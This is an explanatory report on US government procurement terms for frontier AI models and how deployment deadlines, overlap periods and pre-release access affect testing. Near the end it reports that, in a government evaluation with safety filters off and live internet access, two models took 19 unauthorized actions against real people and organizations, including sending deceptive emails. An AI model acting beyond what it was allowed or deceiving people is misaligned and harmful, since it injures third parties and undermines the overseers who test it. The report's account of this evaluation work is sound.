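# Early-access terms in government procurement of frontier AI models and their effect on testing

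## What early-access terms are and which tests they affect

An early-access term is a requirement or agreement that sets when a government gets a new version of an AI model. Governments write these terms for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because developers release new versions several times a year and each can have abilities or faults the previous one lacked. Some terms let officials use the newest model, and others let them examine it. Most written examples come from the United States, where three appeared in the first half of 2026.

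### How a model reaches a government user

A developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind trains a model and settles on the version it plans to sell. Its staff test that version and add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack. The developer may then give a few outside organizations, known as trusted partners, access to the model before releasing it to the public.

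After a model's public release, civil servants still have to wait to use it. Federal agencies mostly use AI through cloud services that meet government security rules, so the developer, or a cloud company that resells the model, first has to add the new version to one of those services. The agency then has to authorize the service, if it has not already, and move its work to the new version.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took this route in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began on June 26 with a limited preview for trusted partners, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute critical of the administration. The news site Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. On August 4, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's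 advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use the models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had FedRAMP authorization.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorizing cloud services for federal use. It reviews a service's security once, so that each agency need not repeat the whole review. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which runs FedRAMP, gave AI services priority for authorization (GSA 2025).

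Even after FedRAMP authorizes a cloud service, a senior official at each agency that wants to use it must still issue an authorization to operate (ATO). The standards agency NIST defines an ATO as a management decision to authorize a system and "to explicitly accept the risk to agency operations". For a cloud service, that risk includes changes the provider may make later, and FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025) told authorizing officials to account for that possibility.

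### Why a model can change during a contract

Most software an agency buys stays the same until the agency installs an update or agrees to a new version. A hosted model, by contrast, runs on the provider's computers, and the agency sends it text and receives text back over a network, so the provider can add a new version or withdraw an old one without touching anything the agency owns. Providers have a reason to withdraw old versions because each one they keep running ties up expensive chips. Many also sell access under a general product name that they sometimes redirect to newer versions, so a customer who has not asked for a fixed version may get a different model under the same name.

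Federal security rules used to slow agencies' access to new capabilities. A cloud provider with government customers had to ask permission before making a significant change to its service. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could notify agencies instead. It explained that the permission requirement had pushed companies into building separate government versions of their products, and that FedRAMP wanted agencies to get the latest capabilities "without undue delay".

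The detailed rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sort changes by their likely effect on security. They list adding a model to an already approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change, as long as the addition does not expose federal customer data to new services. The provider must notify agencies within 10 business days *after* finishing such a change. A "transformative" change, such as a new AI capability that affects federal data differently from existing ones, requires notice at least 30 business days before work starts and again at least 10 business days before. Providers can adopt these rules now, and the rules start to become mandatory in January 2027 for providers with existing certifications, subject to grace periods.

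An agency may therefore learn of a new model only after it is added to the agency's service. The notice must include a summary of the effect on customers and a business or security impact analysis, but it need not include any measure of how well the new model does the agency's work.

The provider also decides which category a change belongs to. Earlier draft guidance, FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, made the provider "solely responsible" for that judgment and expected agencies to assess the provider's procedures for managing change when making the ATO decision. So in practice, the agency approves the provider's process for making changes rather than each change.

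Version numbers give only a rough idea of how much a model has changed. By convention, version 6 is a major version after version 5, and 5.6 is a minor one after 5.5, but the developer picks the number, and no common standard ties it to a difference in behaviour. GPT-5.6 was numbered as a minor version, but the US government still asked OpenAI to hold back its general release. If a contract grants more testing time for major versions than for minor ones without defining those terms, the vendor can determine how much time the agency gets by choosing the version number.

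### The three kinds of early-access term

A **deployment deadline** requires a new model to be in government use within a set number of days after its public release. In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, told its digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of release.

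An **overlap period** is a set time when the buyer can use both the old version and its successor, counted back from the day the vendor retires or replaces the old version. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, would require contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to give agencies 30 days with both models for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. GSA released a revised draft for comment in June.

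**Pre-release access** gives the government a model before outside partners or the public get it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary access for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to other trusted partners. The order applies this to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets.

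All of these documents include a 30-day period, but it means something different in each. For the Department of War, it is the longest acceptable delay between a model's public release and its deployment. In the GSA draft, it is the shortest acceptable trial of a new version alongside the old one. In the executive order, it is the longest time the government would have a model before the partners get it. Suppose a developer plans to show a new major version to partners on June 1, release it publicly on June 15 and retire its predecessor on September 1. Under the executive order, government evaluators could have the model from May 2. The Department of War would want it in use by July 15. An agency with the GSA clause in its contract could count on having both versions only from August 2, although a vendor might well offer the new one sooner.

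Because the order counts from the release to partners, not the release to the public, a long partner preview would give the government access well over 30 days before ordinary customers.

### Who tests the model, and who sees the results

Developers test their own models to find out what a version can do, what serious harm it might help someone cause, and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The developer sees all the results and chooses which to publish, usually in a system card, which accompanies the model and summarizes the tests. A buyer normally sees the published results. The GSA draft would give agencies the right to request system cards and similar documents, but this right covers "existing commercial documentation", so no one would have to run a new test.

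Government evaluators test whether a model endangers national security. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST at the Commerce Department, does much of this work under agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities, but the tested model then differs from the one an agency will buy.

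The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has a narrower task under the June order. Its director consults other officials and uses a classified set of cyber capability tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not name the participating companies. Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests frontier models by arrangement with developers, sometimes before release.

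The results of these evaluations go first to the evaluators and the developer. Experts from across the US government can take part in CAISI's work, and NIST describes one of its aims as "driving voluntary product improvements". The June order provides for sharing the NSA-led assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but not with the agencies that buy the model, so a purchasing office may not know what the government's evaluators found.

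The purchasing agency does the acceptance testing. An office that uses a model to summarize benefit claims needs to know whether the new version summarizes them as accurately as the old one, follows the office's standing instructions and works with its databases. A model could pass every national security test and still fail acceptance testing. It could also do the office's work perfectly and be dangerously able to break into computers, which the office wouldn't notice because processing claims never involves that ability.

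The GSA draft would let the government run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and would require the contractor to supply the tools. The agency would own the results. It could share them with the vendor to help it fix problems but would not have to reveal the test questions, which would make it harder for a vendor to tune a model to the test.

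NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes a March 2026 agreement under which CAISI helps develop ways to measure performance, security and function in real workflows on USAi, a GSA platform. According to GSA, government employees can use USAi to try out models before making procurement decisions. CAISI therefore both evaluates unreleased models and advises agencies that test released ones. NIST uses "pre-deployment" for both kinds of testing, but the "pre-deployment evaluations" in its agreements with developers take place before the public can use a model, while the "pre-deployment assessments" in the agreement with GSA take place before an agency uses it, which may be months later.

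A deployment deadline limits the time for acceptance testing and any remaining authorization work. An overlap period leaves time for acceptance testing and lets staff give both versions the same task and compare the answers. Pre-release access gives government evaluators time to test, but it helps the purchasing agency only if the evaluators share what they learn. It may also shorten the developer's own testing, since the developer needs a version ready to hand over up to a month before its partners receive one.

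### Buying early access and giving it voluntarily

A government can get a model early because it is a customer, or because the developer has agreed to let government experts examine it. Public debate often conflates these two routes, although they rest on different powers and involve different people.

When early access is a condition of purchase, the obligation comes from a contract, and a company that refuses loses the sale. The company that signs the contract may be a reseller that has never trained a model, and the GSA draft would make it responsible for the developer's compliance as well as its own. The Department of War's memorandum instructs the department's own staff to treat the 30-day target as "a primary procurement criterion", and the target applies to vendors once those staff write it into their requests for bids. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*,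 the law firm Holland & Knight told contractors that contract awards may come to depend more on how quickly a vendor updates its models.

A developer that gives an evaluator access to a model is not making a sale. The June order makes this access subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections and to limits on use, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes requiring a licence to release a model. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets the order as giving the government no veto over a launch and leaving developers in control of its timing.

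The confusion is understandable. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which is therefore both an eager buyer of new models and a leading examiner of them. The executive order also covers both testing and use. Its section on pre-release access is about evaluation and the choice of trusted partners, but under an earlier section, the Department of Homeland Security must help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Those organizations would use the models to defend their systems.

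Whether evaluators' access is voluntary is in dispute. The Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only" and points out that the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after the order, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. The framework's terms might help settle the question, but the White House finalized the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers as unknown.

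Even if the critics are right, the pressure they describe does not come from procurement. Export controls can apply to a developer that has no government customers, and a developer's cooperation with the NSA gives a purchasing agency no contractual rights. But WilmerHale warned its clients that the order's voluntary provisions could in time become part of procurement standards and contract requirements. A developer that refused the evaluators access would then risk losing the government's business as well.

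## The case for deploying new models within 30 days of release

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set the 30-day target in a January 9, 2026 Department of War memorandum on turning the US military into an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and must be able to keep updating them at every level of command. He directed the chief digital and AI office, which leads the department's use of AI, to set up a delivery and integration schedule with vendors that allows the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. He also made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

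The word "enables" means that a vendor has to make deployment within 30 days possible, but officials could still hold a model back. However, Hegseth also wrote that troops "must have" the latest models, and GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* described the target as a mandate. Hegseth did not define "latest models", so it is unclear whether the target covers every minor version. "Public release" is also hard to date when a developer starts with a limited preview, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

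The criterion applies to future purchases, so the memorandum does not by itself change any existing contract. Hegseth also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion, alongside speed, and gave the same office 90 days to write benchmarks for it.

In September, President Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes and solicitations would continue, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). By late November the office's website named only Stanley and one deputy, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for the 30-day target.

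### Why the department prefers speed

Hegseth's main reason is competition. He described military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, in which the side that adopts new technology faster has the advantage. This argument is stronger for a commercial model than for a tank or a missile, because a foreign military may be able to use the same product, or a close rival, from the day it goes on sale. If American approval takes six months and developers release several versions a year, troops receive a model that is already out of date.

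Safety is also an argument for moving quickly. Hegseth wrote that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, waiting for approval has its own risk, because staff keep using a version that makes more mistakes. This holds on average, but a new version can still be worse than the old one at a particular task, and an office would not know that without testing it.

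A fixed deadline may also change how the department works. Staff who update a model every few weeks, rather than once every two years, need a repeatable process instead of treating each update as a special project. Hegseth wanted the department to measure "cycle time and adoption rates" for this reason. Officials can also check whether staff have met a deadline set in days. The department's record gives Hegseth some support. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that it had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential". Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) pointed out that the January document was the department's third AI strategy in about four years.

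Hegseth acknowledged that moving fast carries risks, but he judged "the risks of not moving fast enough" to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment" and said the department must accept this. In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, while in a large bureaucracy it often means agreement among the offices involved. Hegseth did not say which he meant, and he did not estimate the risks of delay or of imperfect alignment. He applied his judgment to military AI in general, though it is easier to accept for a model that drafts travel forms than for one that helps choose targets.

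### The President's version

Five months later, Trump made rapid access a policy for all national security agencies. Section 2(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, directs them to give their staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Section 4(a) gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence branches 120 days to review and update their procurement processes. The new processes are to bring in the most advanced models quickly, from more than one vendor, and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

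NSPM-11 covers more agencies than Hegseth's memorandum but sets no deadline for individual models. An intelligence agency could set a 60-day target, or no target, and still comply if its purchasing became faster.

The 120 days ended on October 3. It is unclear whether the agencies finished on time, since no public notice of the updated processes has turned up and intelligence agencies might not announce such changes. On October 20, the Department of War issued new guidance on buying AI. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the guidance carries out Trump's 2025 order that language models bought by the government be truthful and politically neutral. Harper does not mention the 30-day criterion or NSPM-11.

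To help contracting staff apply policy, the department's October guidance gave them a form for choosing the requirements that fit a purchase, and standard wording for solicitations and contracts. The 30-day target would need similar documents to have much effect on routine purchases. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the principles in NSPM-11 to become contract requirements.

### How a buyer could score speed

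In a competitive purchase, a US agency tells bidders which factors it will judge bids on and how much each one matters. Hegseth called speed a "primary" factor, which suggests that it should count heavily. But he didn't give it a weight or scoring method, so contracting offices would have to work these out.

The simplest method is to exclude any bidder that cannot commit to 30 days. An office could instead rate speed on a scale, giving more credit for 10 days than for 30, and weigh that score against accuracy, security and price. Suppose one bidder delivers new versions to government customers in 12 days, while another takes 40 because it spends four weeks testing each version on military tasks. A pass-or-fail rule would eliminate the second bidder before anyone looked at its test results. If speed were rated on a scale, that bidder would lose credit for the delay but could make up the difference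 on reliability.

The office would also have to decide what counts as evidence. The best evidence is probably a record of when each of the bidder's recent models was released publicly and when government customers could first use it. A company new to government work has no such record, but it could point to an existing security authorization or demonstrate an automated process for moving new versions onto government servers. A reseller would need a written commitment from the developer, because it cannot deliver a model it has not received. Similarly, according to the October guidance, contractors closer to the original developer can generally provide more information about a model's neutrality.

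A speed criterion is likely to favour developers that run their own authorized government cloud, since they control most of the steps between release and delivery. It also favours vendors already on a department platform. Resellers and small developers would find it harder to compete, as would any company that adapts its product for government only after finishing the public version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might do well because the department could start installing one on the day it comes out.

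### GenAI.mil

The target matters most for GenAI.mil, the department's shared platform for commercial AI models. Hegseth made it one of seven "pace-setting projects" and wanted it to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at all classification levels. The department announced the platform in December 2025, a month before his memorandum, with Google's Gemini as the first model. By July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

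OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok models joined Gemini in the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that all three were cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's category for sensitive but unclassified data. An official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy capabilities faster than its adversaries could adapt.

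Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join, but a dispute over contract terms ended the plan. Anthropic wanted terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Speed does not help a vendor if the department rejects its terms, and here the department chose to do without one of the leading American developers.

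ChatGPT was slow to reach GenAI.mil by the standard of the January memorandum. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the plan on February 9. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a launch date that then slipped by almost two months. The launch followed "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). So in the best-known case since January, the department did not sacrifice security testing for speed.

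But this was a new vendor's first product on the platform, and an update from a vendor already there should take less time. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Navy engineering officer Sean Courtney (2026) explained how. The military services usually need three to six months or longer to authorize a system, so they cannot meet a 30-day target if each model needs its own authorization. GenAI.mil could let the department authorize the platform once and then add models to it. Officials would still have to check what is new about each model, but not review the servers, login system and data storage every time.

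It is unclear whether any solicitation or contract, including the agreements behind GenAI.mil, has applied the 30-day criterion, and no public example has turned up. Some of the department's agreements with frontier developers predate it. Anthropic's $200 million contract, for example, dates to July 2025, six months before Hegseth wrote the memorandum (University of Oxford, 2026).

### What the memorandum does to testing

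Directly after the paragraph on model parity, Hegseth called for a "wartime approach" to obstacles. He told the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorizations to operate (ATOs) and "test and evaluation and certification", along with blockers in contracting, hiring and other policies that slow experimentation and fielding.

This sentence can be read in two ways. Hegseth wants more data sharing, so a "blocker to data sharing" is anything that gets in its way. A blocker to test and evaluation could likewise be a shortage of test equipment or a long queue for it, and removing that blocker would mean more testing. But the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the items before it, including test and evaluation, are themselves policies that cause delay. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memorandum,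 takes the second view and argues that Hegseth turned oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

The practical effect depends largely on a new body, the Barrier Removal Board. Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up the board and have it meet monthly. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not set by an act of Congress, and escalate other obstacles for a quick decision. The under secretary in charge of these waivers is also one of the officials who receive monthly reports on how fast the pace-setting projects, including GenAI.mil, are deploying.

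The department wrote many of its detailed testing rules itself. Courtney describes a manual by the department's director of operational testing that divides testing into three stages: the model alone, the model connected to other systems, and the model under the conditions of actual use. The manual requires the government to use test data that is independent of the contractor's training data, since a model may do well on examples it has already seen. The board could presumably waive such a requirement where no statute mandates it.

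It cannot waive what Congress has put into law. The defence authorization act for 2026 requires a security policy for AI that covers threats such as model tampering and instructions hidden in the text models process. It also requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop standards and testing procedures for AI models, but according to Courtney, the team's framework is not due until June 2027. Until then, contracting officers have few specific tests they can insist on under the law when a new model arrives and the 30 days begin.

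The board also works case by case, after someone has complained of an obstacle. Courtney considers this a weakness even for speed, because a waiver for one project does not help the next. He proposes a permanent system with three levels instead. Chatbots and document tools would go through automated checks within 72 hours. Models that support missions, such as aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review that builds on tests done by another service. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would go through the full testing process, with no fixed time limit. This would keep the 30-day target for most office software but drop it for systems where a mistake could kill someone.

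### The objection to counting from release

Critics object most to counting the 30 days from the developer's public release. Hegseth's paragraph has no provision for pausing the count if a test finds a fault. Suppose an office discovers on day 25 that a new model misreads supply codes. The office can miss the target, ask for a waiver of the remaining tests, or deploy the model and hope to fix the problem later. The next monthly report would show a delay but not a fault that nobody had looked for, so the target can discourage testing even if no one waives a test.

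Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed. *Governance as a “Blocker”* adds that the department has given officials more freedom to waive rules just as its acquisition workforce is losing, through retirements, buyouts and job cuts, the people who would know when a waiver is unsafe. After Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

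Another complaint, in the magazine Inkstick, is that the department does not measure success by reliability or performance. This is a little overstated, because Hegseth ordered measures of "mission impact" as well as usage, and a model that often failed would presumably score badly on impact. But he did not ask for error rates, and people can use a convenient tool heavily even if it is often wrong.

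### Testing in the field

The department responds that people learn more about a model by using it than by studying it beforehand. Hegseth wrote that the department would measure success through "continuous field experimentation", which means giving a capability to the people who will use it, collecting their feedback "within days not years", and sending out improvements. He also told the chief digital and AI office to set criteria for robust experiments. On this view, 30 days is long enough to make a model available, and much of the testing comes afterwards.

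Large numbers of users find faults quickly. If 100,000 people on GenAI.mil each ask one question a day, a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 will appear about ten times a day, whereas a test with 500 questions would probably miss it. But the fault is found only if the people affected notice it. They will notice if the model refuses to open a file, but they may not notice an invented figure in a summary of a report they have not read, and they are unlikely to detect a weakness that an enemy is waiting to exploit in a crisis. Faults found in field use have also already affected real work, which is acceptable for a draft memo that someone will check but much less so in combat.

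The department is also trying to speed up testing before deployment. ExecutiveGov reported that early in 2026 the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", software that connects to AI models and measures them against benchmarks. With tools like this, an office could run the same tests on every new version within days. They would not help with tests that need soldiers, equipment and a realistic exercise.

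Supporters can also point to NSPM-11's provisions on testing and security. Section 2(c) requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, for AI across the national security agencies. It also bars vendors from materially modifying a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Section 4(b) calls for planning a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. Section 5(e) orders a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices, and Section 5(f) orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI.

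The timing of these provisions weakens the reply somewhat. The test methods and the faster procurement processes had the same 120-day deadline, but officials only had to submit the test methods to the White House for review by then. Agencies could therefore start buying models faster before they had common test methods. NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden-era memorandum and dropped its several layers of review before deployment, as Small Wars Journal (2026) noted.

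In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, two former officials separately assess NSPM-11 and differ on how far to trust its safeguards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo requires both speed and safeguards, although he adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts whether this administration will carry out the safeguards it has written down.

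## The case for government access before release

Supporters of pre-release access want government experts to examine a powerful model before anyone else outside its developer can use it. Their main concern is hacking. Frontier models can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and DiMolfetta recounted that Anthropic kept the first version of its Mythos model from the public for that reason. When a model like this goes on general sale, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, so earlier access would give defenders a head start.

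### Why defenders want a head start

An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. This can take weeks at a hospital or a small utility. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, therefore expects a "near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, thought sectors with few resources would suffer most and need federal help.

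Some members of Congress had already asked for something similar. In a May 13 letter (Office of Representative Latta, 2026), they told the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, that AI could find and exploit flaws at a scale existing processes cannot handle. They wanted more controlled access for trusted defenders and a plan for coordinating a surge in vulnerability reports. The plan matters as much as the access because finding flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, therefore pairs early access with ways to rank and fix flaws.

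Access was uneven before the June order. In April, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had a preview version of Mythos, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). If each agency negotiates separately with each developer, an agency with much to defend can be left without the model. This is a reason for a common procedure even if developers are willing to cooperate.

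A recent episode involving encryption also supports telling the government early. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The conversations began in the summer. In December the NSA issued guidance for organizations and a public warning, which came sooner than the companies expected. The government had months to prepare, but officials could have received this information about the companies' research without running any model. VandeHei also reported that the administration asked the companies to pause the research. The NSA disputes that, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

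The NSA has another use for early access, because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. DiMolfetta, citing The New York Times, wrote that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency that decides whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous may therefore also want to use them. Its experience with hacking probably makes its staff better judges of the danger, but its interest in hacking also means that it would want new models early even if defenders gained nothing.

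### How the June order works

Section 3 of President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models and to design a voluntary framework for getting access to them.

The procedure starts with benchmarking, which means giving models a common set of tasks and scoring the results. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work and consult the Commerce Department, among others. They measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so an American developer may not know in advance whether its next model will be covered. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasted this secrecy with the European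 Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

The framework is meant to let a developer approach the government while a model is still under development. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department helps design the tests but is not listed among those the director consults about a particular model. The order sets no time limit for the decision. It also does not specify whether officials run the tests themselves. If they do, they would presumably need some access to the model before the 30 days begin.

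The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A developer that offered one week would still comply with the order. Section 3 does not make the release depend on the test results.

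The order's protections for a developer's model also cover insider risk and nondisclosure, and developers have good reason to want them. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers set during training, could run the model without paying for its development. Limits on use could also settle whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations while testing it. But the order leaves the details to the framework, and under Section 5 it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. To hold officials to these protections, a developer would need a separate agreement or some other law.

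The developer and the government also jointly choose the trusted partners that get the model next. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems, but the order has no criteria for choosing one company over another. Section 2 adds a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to confirm software flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute patches. These provisions address the worry about unrepaired flaws because partners can use the model to look for weaknesses and the clearinghouse can coordinate the repairs.

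Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is narrower than the explicit prohibition DiMolfetta described, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

### When the 30 days begin

Lawyers and journalists have counted the 30 days of government access back from different releases. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) and Cooley both use the release to trusted partners, while California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* uses "a full public release". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says "before any wider release", which is accurate only if a release to partners counts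 as wider.

The law firms read the text correctly. The word "other" in "other trusted partners" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, a developer with a six-week partner preview could give the model to banks and software companies almost two weeks before the government saw it. That would defeat the purpose of letting officials help choose the partners.

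The order does not cover developers that skip the partner stage and release a model directly to the public. The sensible reading is that the 30 days would then be counted back from the public release, because that is when outsiders first get the model. The framework may address this, but press accounts of it mostly refer to 30 days before "release" without specifying to whom.

### What a purchasing agency gets from the order

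The order sets no condition for buying AI, so an agency may buy a model whose developer refused to take part and need not buy one whose developer cooperated. The law firm Steptoe, in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, suggested that participating developers may get faster procurement because the government will have vetted their technology. But the vetting would be of limited use to most buyers, because the benchmarks measure how good a model is at hacking, not how well it does an office's work. The access provisions also don't cover models below the threshold, however unreliable they are, or models whose main danger is something other than hacking, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

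Even the cyber results may not reach a purchasing agency. The order provides for sharing them only with developers and researchers, though it does not forbid telling buyers. The NSA and CISA belong to departments that buy AI, and the Treasury is itself such a department, so some results may circulate there. A contracting officer at the Department of Agriculture would probably need a security clearance and someone willing to share the findings.

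It is also unclear who decides what to share. Just after the words about sharing, the order gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, and the grammar allows two readings of that phrase. Morrison Foerster reads it as the decision on whether a model is covered. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) read it as also giving the director control over sharing the assessments.

Senator Budd was writing about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported the same instruction, citing people familiar with the matter. Any agency could read CAISI's public reports without a clearance. If the accounts are correct, purchasing offices lost their easiest source of government test results at about the time the President ordered the new classified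 tests. A developer could still pass the findings on to its customers if the framework's nondisclosure terms allow it.

### CAISI's agreements and access abroad

Anthropic and OpenAI joined CAISI's testing programme in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026), the May agreements cover national security risks and capabilities in general, and evaluators can do some of the work in classified settings. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that the terms can change as the technology does.

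These agreements are therefore broader than the June order, which is about cyber capabilities, and they do not depend on the NSA's threshold. A developer could give the same model to CAISI under its own agreement and to other officials under the order, though the two arrangements may merge in practice. Before companies saw the framework, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the main change is that the NSA, rather than a civilian body, decides which models need the closest attention.

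Britain's AI Security Institute also gets much deeper access than an ordinary customer. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that in July the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important cyber-safety filters switched off and a live internet connection. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails, and the institute began building stronger network controls. Both models already had some outside users, so these were not tests before release in the American order's sense. But evaluators who received an unreleased model on similar terms would run the same risk, with no outside users' experience to draw on.

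Other governments may want early access through the American framework, but in August it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. A government that does not qualify would have to deal with developers directly, as the European Commission reportedly did in June when it reached an agreement with Anthropic on Mythos. This might put American officials in an awkward position, because the order lets them help choose who receives a covered model early, and a developer may already have promised it to an ally.

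### The August framework

White House officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and went over it with selected companies on August 4. They did not publish it, so most of what is known comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings.

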